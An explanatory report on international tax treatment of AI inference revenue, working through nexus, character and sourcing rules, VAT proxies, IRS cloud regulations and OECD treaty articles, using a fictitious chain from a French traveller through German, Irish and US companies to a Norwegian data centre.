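# Where AI inference revenue arises when requests pass through resellers and agents in several countries

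## How AI inference is sold and why tax authorities ask where it is used

AI inference means running a trained model to answer a request. Companies that own models sell inference to consumers, to businesses, and to other companies that build it into products they sell. The seller, the buyer, the computers that run the model and the person who reads the answer are often in different countries. A government can tax a purchase, or the profit from it, only under a rule that ties the purchase or profit to its territory. When an answer passes through four companies on its way to a phone in France, several such ties are possible, and lawmakers have to choose one.

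### What the customer pays for

Before selling anything, the model owner trains the model by feeding a program large amounts of data and adjusting a file of numbers, the weights, until the output is good enough to sell. Inference does not change the weights. Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026), four tax advisers at the accounting firm KPMG, point out in *No Need to Reboot* that a customer who types a request supplies instructions and context but changes neither the weights nor the code. The exception is fine-tuning, in which further training, for example on a customer's own data, produces a separate, altered copy of the weights.

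Sellers usually measure inference in tokens. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) defines a token as a piece of data, such as a word, that a language model uses to process information and produce a response. The price is usually fixed for a set number of tokens, with input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes) counted separately. For example, a traveller's question and the timetable an app attaches to it might come to 4,000 input tokens, and the answer to 1,000 output tokens. At fictitious prices of 2 euros per million input tokens and 10 euros per million output tokens, the input costs 0.8 cents and the output 1 cent, for a total of 1.8 cents. This calculation uses only token counts and prices, so the total would be the same for a traveller in Lyon or Lima, and the location has to come from another record.

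Some customers pay a flat subscription instead. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, offers unusually detailed figures because it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. Its revenue was 41 million dollars in 2023 and 16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. In 2025, about 3.8 billion dollars came from metered use and 789 million from subscriptions, and the United States made up nearly two-thirds of sales, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026).

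### Agents and orchestrators

A simple chatbot answers a request with one run of the model. An agent is software that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, often calling other services. In an example from the research firm Sacra, a developer gives Anthropic's Claude Code a bug to fix, and it reads the project's files, edits them, runs tests and returns the changes for review. Each step sends the model at least one more request, so a single sentence from a user can set off dozens of billable runs.

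An orchestrator is a company or program that splits a task and sends the parts to several models or agents. A travel orchestrator might send the train search to one company's agent and the itinerary drafting to another company's model, and pay both companies. The person planning the trip sees one app and one price.

Anthropic anticipates in its prospectus that millions of autonomous collaborators will work on assignments that last for weeks, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). It also warned investors that it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deploys it. This uncertainty complicates tax as well as liability, because a sales tax normally starts from a contract between a seller and a buyer. If it is unclear whether an agent's purchase binds the business behind it, it may also be unclear who the buyer is.

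### Who the seller is

The seller of record is the company that contracts with the customer and is legally the seller. It need not be the company that runs the computers, sends the bill or takes the money. Plowgian and colleagues group these sales into three arrangements between a model owner, a customer and a hyperscaler (a cloud company that rents out computing on a very large scale).

In a direct sale, the model owner is the seller of record. Plowgian and colleagues have in mind a group that owns both the model and the cloud, as Google does when it sells its Gemini models through Google Cloud. A model owner without its own cloud can also sell direct, buying the computing it needs.

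In a resale, the cloud company is the seller of record. It has a contract with the customer, and a separate contract with the model owner gives it the right to sell access to the model. It often pays the model owner a share of the revenue. OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud seem to fit this pattern. The Decoder, relaying a report by The Information, wrote that OpenAI treats Microsoft as the primary provider of Azure sales and counts only its 20 percent cut as revenue.

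In a marketplace sale, the model owner is again the seller of record, although the customer may never deal with it. The cloud company lists and hosts the model, collects the payment, and passes it on to the model owner after deducting a fee for arranging the sale and a charge for the storage and computing the customer used.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers Claude by two routes that divide these roles differently. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the inference, but its product page, *Claude (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, carries the line "Sold by: Anthropic". On the newer route, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the inference and processes the content of the requests, while AWS handles access and billing and processes the billing and identity data. A company other than the seller may therefore hold the evidence of who the customer is and where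 they are.

According to AWS's *Billing*, Anthropic meters usage on that newer route every hour, prices the tokens in dollars, subtracts any negotiated discount and converts the result into units worth one cent each. AWS puts the units on the customer's monthly bill and applies the tax settings of the customer's account. Fifty dollars of usage with a 20 percent discount becomes 40 dollars, or 4,000 units. A tax inspector who had only the number of units could tell how much the customer was charged but not how many tokens the customer used.

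One company can bill a customer while another has to issue the tax invoice. According to AWS's *Tax Help for Buyers*, when a Colombian customer buys from a Colombian seller on AWS's marketplace, AWS acts as marketplace operator. It issues a commercial invoice that includes Colombian value added tax and remits the tax to the seller of record, which must issue the tax invoice.

Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, citing Reuters, puts the share that came through Amazon and Google in 2025 at 47 percent, or about 2.16 billion dollars, of which the two companies kept around 16 percent. They were also collecting 60 percent of the 909 million dollars that customers owed Anthropic at the end of that year.

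Companies disagree about whose revenue it is when AI is sold through a reseller. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that if a customer pays 100 dollars for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic books the whole 100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI books only its own share of some partner sales. The accounting treatment depends on which company is the principal, meaning the one that controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivery. (Accountants call the go-between an agent, which has nothing to do with AI agents.) Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

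The choice between booking gross and net revenue matters more when the reseller takes a larger cut. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios in September 2026 that booking only the net amount would lower its revenue by 6 to 10 percent. That range fits 2025, when the cloud companies' cut was just under 8 percent of all revenue, but it looks too low for 2026. Fees to channel partners rose by 2.7 billion dollars in the first half of the year (Haranas 2026, *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*), and that increase alone is about a sixth of the half-year's revenue. A tax on gross revenue therefore needs its own rule about whose revenue the 100 dollars is, since companies do not all account for it the same way.

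Plowgian and colleagues argue that software companies have long rented out programs over the internet under the same three arrangements, and that tax law needs no radical change for AI. The comparison works well for dealings between a model owner, a cloud company and its customer. But their analysis concentrates on the companies that provide access to models, and many of those companies' customers are sellers themselves. Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, started from a general-purpose model and is sold to law firms, and an agent or orchestrator can add several more sales after that.

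### One chain of sales

In an example with fictitious figures, a consumer in France pays 100 euros, before tax, to a travel app company in Germany for a planned trip. The app company pays 60 euros to an orchestrator company in Ireland, which pays 40 euros to a cloud reseller in the United States. The reseller pays 30 euros to the US company that owns the model. The model runs in a data centre in Norway.

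| Seller | Buyer | Invoice (euros) | Seller keeps (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel app company, Germany | Consumer, France | 100 | 40 |
| Orchestrator, Ireland | Travel app company, Germany | 60 | 20 |
| Cloud reseller, United States | Orchestrator, Ireland | 40 | 10 |
| Model company, United States | Cloud reseller, United States | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 230 | 100 |

The invoices total 230 euros although the consumer spends 100, because each seller's price includes what it paid the company before it. The amounts the four sellers keep add up to 100 euros. Norway appears on none of the invoices. The model company pays for the data centre out of its 30 euros, and it might move the work elsewhere without telling anyone along the chain. For example, Anthropic warns that requests to its own platform on AWS may run on a different cloud, though customers can restrict processing to a chosen geography.

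Small changes in the contracts alter the totals. If the cloud company runs a marketplace instead of reselling, the model company sells to the Irish orchestrator for 40 euros and pays the cloud company a 10-euro fee. Each company keeps the same amount as before, and the traveller notices no difference. But the invoices now total 210 euros, and the model company's gross revenue rises from 30 euros to 40. The model company also now has a customer in Ireland, whereas its only customer before was American.

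Trade statistics would show France importing 100 euros of services from Germany, Germany importing 60 from Ireland, and Ireland importing 40 from the United States. That is 200 euros of international trade for 100 euros of consumption, and the figures would not show that a French traveller was using an American model. The example includes Ireland because it handles so much of this trade. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), puts the Ireland–United States and Ireland–Germany routes among the largest flows of digital services in the world. The standard statistics also do not separate sales to businesses from sales to consumers, or sales within a corporate group from sales between unrelated parties, and tax treatment often depends on both distinctions.

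### Nexus, character and sourcing

Arguments about taxing this chain often run three questions together.

Nexus is the link a business must have with a country before that country may tax it. A company can have nexus for one tax but not for another, even on the same sale. Since 1928, according to Hebous and colleagues, the treaty system has let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has enough physical presence there, typically a "permanent establishment" such as an office. If the German app company has no office or staff in France, France generally cannot tax its profit. France can still charge consumption tax on the traveller's purchase, because the registration rules for modern consumption taxes cover foreign sellers that have no local office.

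A payment's character is what the payment is for. The 40 euros that the Irish orchestrator pays might be the price of a service, or it might be a royalty, a payment for the right to use something like software. Plowgian and colleagues call character a "threshold question" because in US income tax it decides which rule assigns the income to a country. It can also affect nexus. Treaties generally give the country where income arises wider rights to tax passive income, which traditionally includes royalties, than to tax business profits. Treating the 40 euros as a royalty instead of a service fee could therefore let Ireland tax an American company with no presence there, though treaties often restrict or eliminate such taxes.

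Sourcing means assigning revenue or income to a country. The model company's 30 euros could be sourced to the United States, where its customer is, or to Norway, where the model runs. They could also be sourced to Ireland or Germany, where the businesses that bought the inference further down the chain are based, or to France, where the traveller is.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if everyone agreed that the 30 euros belonged to France, France would still need nexus before it could tax the model company. France could pass a law declaring that any company with enough French users has nexus, but Hebous and colleagues note that such laws leave open how much profit the country may tax. They add that under the traditional rules the amount may be little or nothing when the company has no people, assets or risks there. A withholding tax, which the payer deducts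 and hands to its own government, avoids the nexus problem but works best when the payer is a resident business, and here the only payer in France is a person on holiday.

### Why each tax needs a country

Hebous and colleagues associate sales to consumers mainly with consumption taxes and sales to businesses mainly with income taxes. In the example, the app company sells to a consumer, and the other three sales are between businesses.

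Value added tax (VAT), which about 170 countries charge, is a tax on final consumption that businesses collect in stages, so the seller has to know which country the consumer is in. A digital services tax (DST) is charged on the gross revenue that large companies earn from specified digital services. Governments base their claim to that revenue on the users in their countries, so the company has to divide its users by country. Income tax is charged on profit, and a country must show that the business has nexus there, or that the income arises there, before taxing a share of it. A token tax, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Californian politician Tom Steyer have both proposed in outline, would be charged on each token, and whoever drafted it would have to decide whether a token counts where the seller is, where the computers are or where the user is.

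Hebous and colleagues favour broader taxation at the destination, where customers are, and expect tax systems to continue moving that way. In the chain above, that would give most weight to France. The American model company has no contract with anyone in France, and there are three companies between it and the traveller.

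## What the "place of use" of an AI request can mean

A rule that follows the end user gives France the strongest claim to tax the trip in the example. But "where the AI was used" could point to other countries. Suppose the traveller lives in Lyon, sends the request from a phone during a stopover in Italy, and is planning the trip as a present for a sister in Spain. The Irish orchestrator pays the US cloud reseller its 40 euros from a bank account in Luxembourg. Seven countries now have some connection to that 40-euro sale.

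| Candidate place | Country in the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Norway | Where the computers run and draw power |
| Seller | United States | Where the company that sells access does business |
| Direct buyer's establishment | Ireland | Where the company named in the contract has its office |
| Payer's bank | Luxembourg | Where the money comes from |
| Device | Italy | Where the request physically started |
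| Person who gave the instruction | France | Where the human who wanted the work done lives |
| Person who benefits | Spain | Where the result makes a difference to someone |

### Why a government might pick each place

A government might tax AI at the data centre because the computers there use local electricity and water. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a tax on tokens with taxes on data-centre computing, electricity and water. A tax on computing covers both training and inference, while a token tax mostly misses training. Large companies could avoid a tax on purchases of computing by building their own data centres, unless the tax also covered computing they supply to themselves.

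The data centre is also the obvious candidate for the place of performance. US income tax, as Ault and Bradford (1990) described it in *Taxing International Income*, assigns income from services to the country where the supplier performs them. But the place of performance is a poor guide to the place of use. Hebous and colleagues give the example of a streaming company based abroad. If a country charges VAT only on services performed within its borders, it collects nothing from its own viewers. In the travel example, the same rule would give Norway the right to tax the holiday, even though the traveller is not in Norway.

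The International VAT/GST Guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which officials from 104 jurisdictions and international organisations endorsed in 2015, explain that the seller's country is easy to establish and used to be a fair guide to where services were used, because people mostly bought them from local businesses. The seller's country can also be defended on principle, at least for income tax. Cole argues in *Tariffs by Another Name* that under a tax based on where customers are, a US software firm with servers in northern Virginia could owe income tax in dozens of countries whose public infrastructure it does not use. Cole objects less to VAT, because its credits prevent the same value from being taxed twice.

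For sales between businesses, the OECD recommends using the country where the customer has its permanent business presence. A business normally buys services for its own operations, so its location can serve as a proxy for the place of use. The seller can also identify the customer from the contract. The approach works less well in a long chain, because the Irish orchestrator's operations consist largely of passing work on to a German company.

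The country of the payer's bank is a weaker candidate for the place of use. Payments leave records, but multinational groups often have one company pay the whole group's bills, and the OECD treats the payer's location as irrelevant when assigning a sale between businesses to a country. For a consumer, the country of the bank account can be evidence of where the person lives.

The device's location best fits the everyday sense of "where". If the traveller used the app to translate a menu in Milan, most people would say the use took place in Italy. The OECD recommends a similar rule for haircuts, restaurant meals and museum visits, which normally require the customer and the provider to be in the same place. For services that consumers buy remotely, such as streaming or online software, it recommends the country where the customer usually lives. Under that rule, the place of use is France,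 where the traveller lives, even during a holiday in Italy. A customer's home is easier to identify than a temporary location, businesses often collect evidence of it anyway, and residents gain no tax advantage by buying from a low-tax country.

Several people benefit from this request, which makes it hard to tax consumption where the benefit falls. The sister in Spain receives the present, her hotel gains a booking, and the traveller enjoys giving the present. Some VAT laws refer to the place of "effective use or enjoyment". According to Millar (2008), in *The Impact of GST and VAT on Cross-Border Transactions*, officials rarely read this as an instruction to find the actual place of use. They usually use a proxy, a feature of the sale that stands in for it. Australia's tax commissioner, for example, took the phrase to mean the location of the person who receives the service.

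### The argument that AI use has a country

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens that would apply only to final consumption. They want governments to collect it where people use the tokens instead of where the model runs, so that countries without AI companies would also receive some of the money. A proposal like this takes for granted that AI use can be assigned to a country. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

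1. Each request has one user.
2. That user has one location.
3. The location persists through the chain, so that every company's sale of the same work belongs to the same country.
4. The people who apply the tax can know the location.

If all four are true, every request belongs to exactly one country, and the only remaining task is to record which one. Whether anyone can know a request's location depends on what a provider can observe, but this question arises only if the request has a location.

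A location is unknown when it exists but someone lacks the evidence to identify it. For example, if a phone in Italy connects through a network in Sweden, the provider may wrongly conclude that the phone is in Sweden, and better records could correct the mistake. A location is undefined when even complete evidence would not settle it. The OECD describes a technician in one country who takes control of a computer in another and repairs it with keystrokes, through equipment in several more. Even with all these facts known, the OECD finds it difficult to say whether the repair takes place where the technician is, where the computer is, or somewhere in between.

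Xu (2022), in *A Multilateral Option for VAT in International Trade?*, names two challenges that digital trade poses for VAT: finding the place of consumption and collecting the tax. The first suggests that consumption has a definite place. Ault and Bradford denied that income has one, writing that its source "is not a well-defined economic idea". Economists define income as what a person consumes plus the change in what the person owns. A new drug formula can make its owner much richer, but that gain has no natural location, and in their view any location assigned to it is arbitrary. They also thought that consumption presumably happens where the consumer lives, so their argument is a weaker objection to a tax on the traveller's purchase than to a tax on the model company's profit.

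Mitchell Kane, a legal scholar, defends the idea that income has a location in *A Defense of Source Rules in International Taxation* (2015). According to *Mitchell Kane's defense of source rules* (Shaviro 2016), Kane asks why the definition of that location has to come from economics. Defining "household" for tax purposes also requires first deciding what the definition is for. Shaviro imagines writing a book in Bengali in New York and selling it in India and Bangladesh. The income arises in the United States if its location depends on where the author worked, and in South Asia if it depends on where the readers are. Shaviro had taken these two answers as evidence that the concept is incoherent, while Kane sees a choice between two workable definitions. On either view, a legislature has to choose, because more evidence about where the author worked or where the readers are would not settle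 the matter.

### An employee of a US firm working from Japan

A consulting firm in Chicago pays for an AI assistant, and one of its analysts uses it for three weeks from a hotel room in Osaka. The laptop has a definite location, but the provider may not know it, especially if the traffic passes through the firm's network in Chicago.

Even when the laptop's location is known, the user could be either the analyst, who types the questions, or the firm, which pays and uses the answers. The use is in Japan if the user is the analyst and in the United States if it is the firm. No further fact about the laptop, the analyst or the firm settles which one is the user, so the premise that each request has one user holds only after a rule specifies who that is.

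The OECD looks to the business agreement, so the firm is the customer and the location of the hotel room doesn't matter. But the answer can change if the firm also has an office in Osaka and the analyst is working for that office, even if the analyst types the same questions on the same laptop. When a company has establishments in several countries, the OECD recommends giving the right to tax to the country of the establishment that uses the service, which in this case would be Japan.

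Length of stay causes a similar difficulty for private customers. A customer who stays in Osaka for three weeks is a visitor, and after three years Osaka is their home, but there is no natural date on which this changes. Countries can set a date by law, but they may choose different ones.

### An agent that runs overnight with nobody present

A shipping company in Lisbon might have an agent that checks freight prices at two every morning and books the cheapest. The manager who wrote its instructions in March may be asleep or on a flight to Canada when it runs. No one uses a phone or laptop to make the request, and locating the server that runs the agent's program would only identify another data centre. A tax based on the location of the user's device therefore cannot be applied, however good the records are.

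A tax based on the location of the person who gave the instruction needs a rule for when to determine that location. If a manager wrote an instruction in March and an agent carries it out tonight, the tax could use the manager's location on either date. The manager might have moved to Madrid or left the company in between.

The company is much easier to place. It signed the contract, wants the bookings and is in Lisbon, so a rule based on the customer's business location gives the same result at any hour. A rule based on residence works equally well for a private person in Lyon who sets an agent to watch for cheap flights. Requests that an agent sends while no one is awake cause trouble only for taxes that follow devices or people's movements.

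The seller may still not know the location. If the agent buys port data from another company's agent, the seller may see only a program with a payment account. That program acts for a business in Lisbon, which a tax inspector with access to the contracts could find.

### One forecast for offices in ten countries

A retail company buys a single demand forecast for 50,000 euros, and its offices in ten countries all use it to plan their orders. The user and the locations of its offices are known, but the user does not have a single location.

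The company cannot divide the forecast among its ten offices by counting what each one used, as it could with lunches, because every office uses the whole forecast and leaves just as much for the others. If the German office has 40 percent of the staff and 15 percent of the sales, its share of the price is 20,000 euros by staff and 7,500 euros by sales, and both calculations are accurate.

The OECD accepts that companies may need to split such a bill by a formula, which should be "fair and reasonable" and hard to manipulate. It says these formulas involve some estimate of each office's actual use. That description fits a law firm's services, where someone could in principle record the hours spent on each office's problems. For the forecast, there is no true share to estimate, so the formula itself determines the split.

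Shaviro gives a parallel from income tax. A US company and a French company would each earn $1 million on their own, but under common ownership they earn $2.5 million together. Shaviro sees no good answer to where the extra half million arose, because neither company could have earned it alone.

The choice of formula often doesn't change how much VAT anyone ends up paying, because an office that can reclaim all its VAT ends up paying none on the forecast, whatever its share. The choice matters for banks, schools and others that cannot reclaim all their VAT, and it would matter for every business under a tax on gross revenue.

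### A report sold to Brazil next month

In November a research company in Dublin has its agents write a report on the coffee trade, and the agents send 3,000 requests to a model. In December a buyer in São Paulo pays 2,000 euros for the report.

If the buyer had ordered the report in advance, the requests already had a Brazilian end user in November. The model company probably did not know this, but the Dublin company did. Without an advance order, the requests had no end user when the model answered them, and they would never have one if nobody bought the report. If a Canadian bought a second copy in January, the same 3,000 requests would then have end users in two countries.

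The premise that the location persists through the chain therefore fails in every outcome of this example. The requests came from a company in Dublin, and the reader appeared later, somewhere else. If a tax charged on the model company in November depended on the reader's country, whoever assessed it would have to wait for a sale, guess the country, or use Ireland instead.

VAT avoids the difficulty because, under the OECD's approach, the place of each sale in the chain is decided separately, whatever the customer later does with the purchase. The model company's sale is taxable in Ireland, and the Dublin company's sale is taxable in Brazil. The Dublin company exports the report free of Irish VAT and reclaims any VAT on its purchases, so Brazil can tax the full 2,000 euros.

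### Why VAT laws use proxies

The OECD's main reason for using proxies is that a seller normally has to charge VAT by the time the customer can start using the service, and usually cannot know by then where the use will happen. The rules therefore rely on what the seller knows or can find out at that point. Millar describes the place of taxation for a consumer purchase as a prediction, since VAT taxes what people spend and presumes that the price reflects the value of their future consumption. Someone in Lyon who pays for a year of an AI assistant in January may use it in ten countries before December, or never use it, but France still taxes the subscription in January.

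A proxy has a different purpose in a sale between businesses. In VAT theory only private individuals consume, so the Chicago firm, the Lisbon shipping company and the retail company consume nothing. The law still needs a place for each of their purchases, so that the tax can pass through the business and reach a consumer in the right country. Millar adds that this place should have some connection to where the business's own sales are likely to be taxed. "Place of use" can therefore mean a consumer's home in one sale and a convenient point for passing on the tax in the sale before it.

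Besides ignorance about the future, another reason for proxies is to reduce disputes over which facts matter. Millar argues that if a law said only "tax where consumption takes place", taxpayers and officials would each look for features of the sale that seemed to point to a place, and they might choose different ones even if both had every relevant document. Naming the features in the law makes this less likely and gives governments a common language for discussing who should tax what. Australia's law relied more on general principles, and by August 2008 its tax office had issued 769 pages of rulings on international questions, including 543 pages on a single section about exported services.

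Proxies prevent conflict between countries only if the countries choose compatible ones. If Norway taxed the traveller's purchase because the model runs in Norway, and France taxed it because the traveller lives in France, the traveller would pay tax twice. If France instead taxed only requests processed in French data centres, and Norway taxed only purchases by Norwegian residents, neither would tax this purchase, even though both had all the facts.

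## Whether a payment for AI inference is for a service or for a right

Income taxes use proxies too, and the character of a payment determines which one applies. The US Treasury Department and the IRS give an example in their January 2025 regulations, in which a website offers the same film in three ways. A customer who streams it pays for a service, one who downloads it for a limited period leases a copy, and one who downloads it to keep buys a copy. US law generally places the service income where the website's owner does the work, the lease income where the customer uses the copy, and the income from many sales at the buyer's billing address.

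Inference is harder to classify because, when the same work is resold, one sale can be of a service and the other of a right.

### Access over a network is a service

The IRS defines a cloud transaction as one that gives a person on-demand network access to computer hardware, digital content or "other similar resources". It classifies every cloud transaction as a service. A 2019 draft had allowed some to be leases, but neither the officials nor the companies that commented could think of a realistic example. The provider normally keeps control of the servers and software, and can replace servers without asking the customer.

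Separate rules cover transfers of digital content, which here means programs and other digital works protected by copyright. A buyer who receives only a copy has bought or leased that copy, while one who receives a copyright right usually has a licence and pays royalties. The regulations list four such rights: to make copies for distribution to the public, prepare derivative works, perform the work publicly, and display it publicly.

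Many products mix these elements. For example, a word processor may run partly on a laptop and partly on a distant server. Under the old rules, a software seller had to classify each element separately unless it was trivial. In the Federal Register's *TD 10022* (2025), the government predicts that separating the elements will stay difficult and may get harder as technology develops. The whole transaction is now classified by its predominant character, which is the character of the element that gives the customer the primary benefit. If the seller cannot reasonably identify that benefit, it looks at how a typical customer uses the product. Failing that, it looks at marketing, development costs and prices.

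Plowgian and colleagues classify ordinary inference as a cloud transaction because the customer sends requests and receives answers while the model stays on the seller's side. This holds whether or not copyright protects the weights, since access to "similar resources" also counts as a cloud transaction.

Resale alone doesn't change this result. In one IRS example, a parent company hosts a program and its foreign subsidiary sells access to it. The subsidiary invoices customers and collects the money but doesn't run the program. The IRS treats both the parent's sale to the subsidiary and the subsidiary's sales to customers as services. It added the example after two commenters complained that some countries treat a reseller's income as royalties and withhold tax from it.

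The travel chain looks much like that example. The model company runs the model in Norway, and the US reseller only sells access to it. The reseller's 30 euros and the Irish orchestrator's 40 euros therefore both look like payments for services. The German app company and the traveller are even further from the model, and they pay for planning work.

### When the reseller runs the model itself

The 30 euros may become payment for a right instead of a service if the model company gives the reseller a copy of the model, which the reseller runs in its own data centre in Norway. The orchestrator still sends requests, receives answers and pays 40 euros for a service, but the reseller now possesses the model and has permission to earn money with it.

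The IRS analyses a similar chain for a video website. People who make videos upload them and allow the site to show them in return for a share of its revenue. The site's payment to them is for a licence, while viewers who stream the videos receive a service. The two transactions therefore differ in character, although they involve the same video.

For AI, Plowgian and colleagues split the copied model into two parts, the computer program and the file of weights. They assume that copyright protects the program but not the weights, which come from a training process rather than a human author. The law on this is unsettled. If the program provides the primary benefit, they expect the 30 euros to be rent for a leased copy. If the weights do, the digital content rules don't apply, and general tax principles would probably make the 30 euros a royalty. Their description of the weights as the model's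 "brain" seems to favour treating the payment as a royalty. They also find it artificial to separate two parts that work only together, and suggest that the rules for leased software could cover both.

Parts of the government's explanation weaken the case for treating the payment as rent. One commenter asked about a company that gives software to a foreign affiliate, which is allowed to run an online service with it but not to sell copies or make derivative works. The IRS answered that using software to provide a cloud service generally exercises a copyright right, either public performance or public display. It relied on the Supreme Court's 2014 Aereo decision, about a company that retransmitted television broadcasts to subscribers over the internet. A reseller that hosts a model is in a similar position to the affiliate, so even its payment for the program may be a royalty.

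The suggestion to extend the software rules to the weights also has little official support. Commenters had already asked the government to include material that can't be copyrighted but that contracts protect in a similar way. According to the Federal Register, officials refused because contractual restrictions may not fit rules built on copyright, but they left open the possibility of separate guidance.

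### Which country each character leads to

The source of service income does not depend on where the payer is based, where the parties signed the contract or where payment is made. The leading case, Commissioner v. Piedras Negras Broadcasting Co., concerned a radio station in Mexico that broadcast to listeners in the United States. In 1942 a federal appeals court held that the station's income was foreign because its capital and labour were in Mexico, even though much of its audience was American. By the same reasoning, running a model in Norway for a traveller in Lyon produces no service income in France.

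Rents and royalties arise in the country where the property is located or used. That rule is easy to apply to a machine, but Plowgian and colleagues find two competing answers for intangible property. Sanchez v. Commissioner (1946) concerned royalties that a US corporation paid to a foreign individual for US and foreign patent rights. Plowgian and colleagues read the case as placing the use where the licensee carries on the business that gives rise to the royalties. In three revenue rulings, which are its published statements of position, from 1968, 1972 and 1984, the IRS instead placed the use of copyrights and trademarks where people consume the goods and where the law protects the rights.

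The table applies these tests to the 30 euros, in the version where the reseller runs the model in Norway.

| Character of the 30 euros | Test for source | Likely country |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Where the seller's capital and labour are | United States, where the model company's staff work |
| Rent for the program | Where the property is located or used | Norway |
| Royalty, following Sanchez | Where the licensee does its business | Norway, the United States or both |
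| Royalty, following the revenue rulings | Where people consume the product and the law protects the right | Possibly France |

France could have a claim only under the last test, which has to be stretched somewhat to cover AI. The rulings dealt with copyrighted and trademarked goods, but a traveller who reads an itinerary consumes text that the model generated and never receives a copy of the weights. If "consumption" instead means the reseller's own sales, it takes place in Ireland, where the reseller's customer is.

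The source of income matters even when an American seller has an American buyer. Mondaq's *New IRS Regulations Address Cross Border Cloud Computing and Digital Infrastructure Transactions* explains that source affects whether foreign sellers owe US tax and whether US sellers can claim credits for foreign tax. Suppose Ireland treated the orchestrator's 40-euro payment as a royalty and withheld 10 percent, a fictitious rate, with no treaty to prevent it. The reseller would lose 4 euros, or 40 percent of the 10 euros it would otherwise keep. It would want to subtract the 4 euros from its US tax, but if the United States treats the payment as a fee for a service the reseller performed there, the income is domestic and the credit may be unavailable.

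The IRS (2025) proposed a specific source rule for cloud income alongside the final regulations. According to EY (2025), the proposal relies on the costs of intangible property, personnel and tangible property. If 70 percent of a model company's relevant costs were for researchers and support staff in the United States and 30 percent were for servers in Norway, 9 of its 30 euros would come from Norway. The proposal would therefore give weight to the people who built the model as well as the machines that run it, but not to the customer's country.

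Thomson Reuters' *IRS Makes a Move on Cloud Transaction Sourcing Rule* reports that the Software Coalition and the Silicon Valley Tax Directors Group called for the proposed source rule to be withdrawn. The Software Coalition argued that existing case law was sufficient and that the IRS should wait until AI models were "better understood" before writing rules for them. In May 2026, BDO's *New IRS Rules for Digital Content and Cloud Transactions* still described the source rule as a proposal.

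### Why fine-tuning raises the risk of a royalty

Suppose the Irish orchestrator pays the reseller to fine-tune the model on 50,000 of its past itineraries and to run the altered copy for it.

Plowgian and colleagues think the orchestrator still pays for a service, as long as it gets no property right in the new file. Customers can often only send requests to the altered weights, and cannot download them, own them or move them to another cloud company. A customer that could take the file away would have a stronger claim to have acquired property, and the analysis would be less certain.

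The larger effect is on the reseller's payment to the model company. The reseller now has permission to let its customers change the weights, and Plowgian and colleagues expect it to pay mainly for that permission. They say this would usually make the payment a royalty under general tax principles.

Copyright law offers a separate route to the same result. The right to make a derivative work is one of the four copyright rights, and an altered model resembles a derivative of the original. The IRS refused a commenter's request to count this right only when the buyer could also distribute the new work to the public. It does allow minor changes, such as correcting small errors in a program to make it work on the buyer's computer, when the program's basic functions remain the primary benefit. It is debatable whether training on 50,000 itineraries is a minor change, because the altered file may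 differ only slightly from the original, but the customer pays extra for that difference.

### Business profits and royalties in treaties

A tax treaty may limit what a country can collect even if its domestic law calls a payment a royalty. Under the OECD's model treaty, which many countries follow, a payment for inference would mainly fall under Article 7, which covers business profits and contains the permanent-establishment rule, or Article 12, which covers royalties. Article 12 takes priority when a payment fits its definition of royalties.

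Whether a payment for AI inference is a royalty or a service fee matters because many tax treaties let the payer's country withhold tax on royalties. The OECD model treaty lets only the seller's home country tax them, so under its text the distinction would make little difference for a seller without a permanent establishment.

Article 12 defines royalties as payments for the use of, or the right to use, copyrights, patents, trademarks, secret formulas or processes, and a few similar things. The definition also covers payments for information about industrial, commercial or scientific experience, usually called know-how.

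Plowgian and colleagues expect payments from ordinary inference customers to fall under Article 7. They rely on two comparisons in the OECD's commentary. Someone who downloads a song or text for their own use pays for the data, even though saving it makes a copy. A company that sends signals through a satellite without taking possession of it generally pays for a service. An inference customer similarly receives output without taking possession of the model.

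The OECD's treaty commentary also generally separates the parts of a mixed contract unless one is trivial, while US regulations give the whole transaction one character. Suppose a hosting reseller pays 30 euros, of which 10 are for the program and 20 for the weights. If a tax authority following the commentary treats the weights as a secret formula, it could call 20 euros a royalty and 10 euros business profits. Under the US rule, the full 30 euros could be a royalty, so the two countries could classify 10 euros differently even if they agreed on the facts.

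### The argument from know-how

Plowgian and colleagues say that some governments already argue that payments by inference customers are royalties, and expect these arguments to rest on know-how. The argument would be that a model contains its owner's secret experience, and that each answer passes a little of it to the customer.

One argument against treating the payment as one for know-how is that the customer never sees the weights. Under the OECD's commentary, a supplier of know-how hands over existing, undisclosed information that the buyer can then use independently, while a service provider uses its own skills to do a job. A traveller who uses AI to plan a journey learns which trains to take but not how to build a model that plans journeys, and needs to pay again to plan the next trip.

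Plowgian and colleagues call the governments' position unfounded. They work for a firm that sells tax advice to companies, and sellers of inference generally face less withholding tax if their view prevails. Their argument is still strong where customers only send requests, because it closely follows the OECD's distinction. No tax authority has tested it in a comparably detailed analysis.

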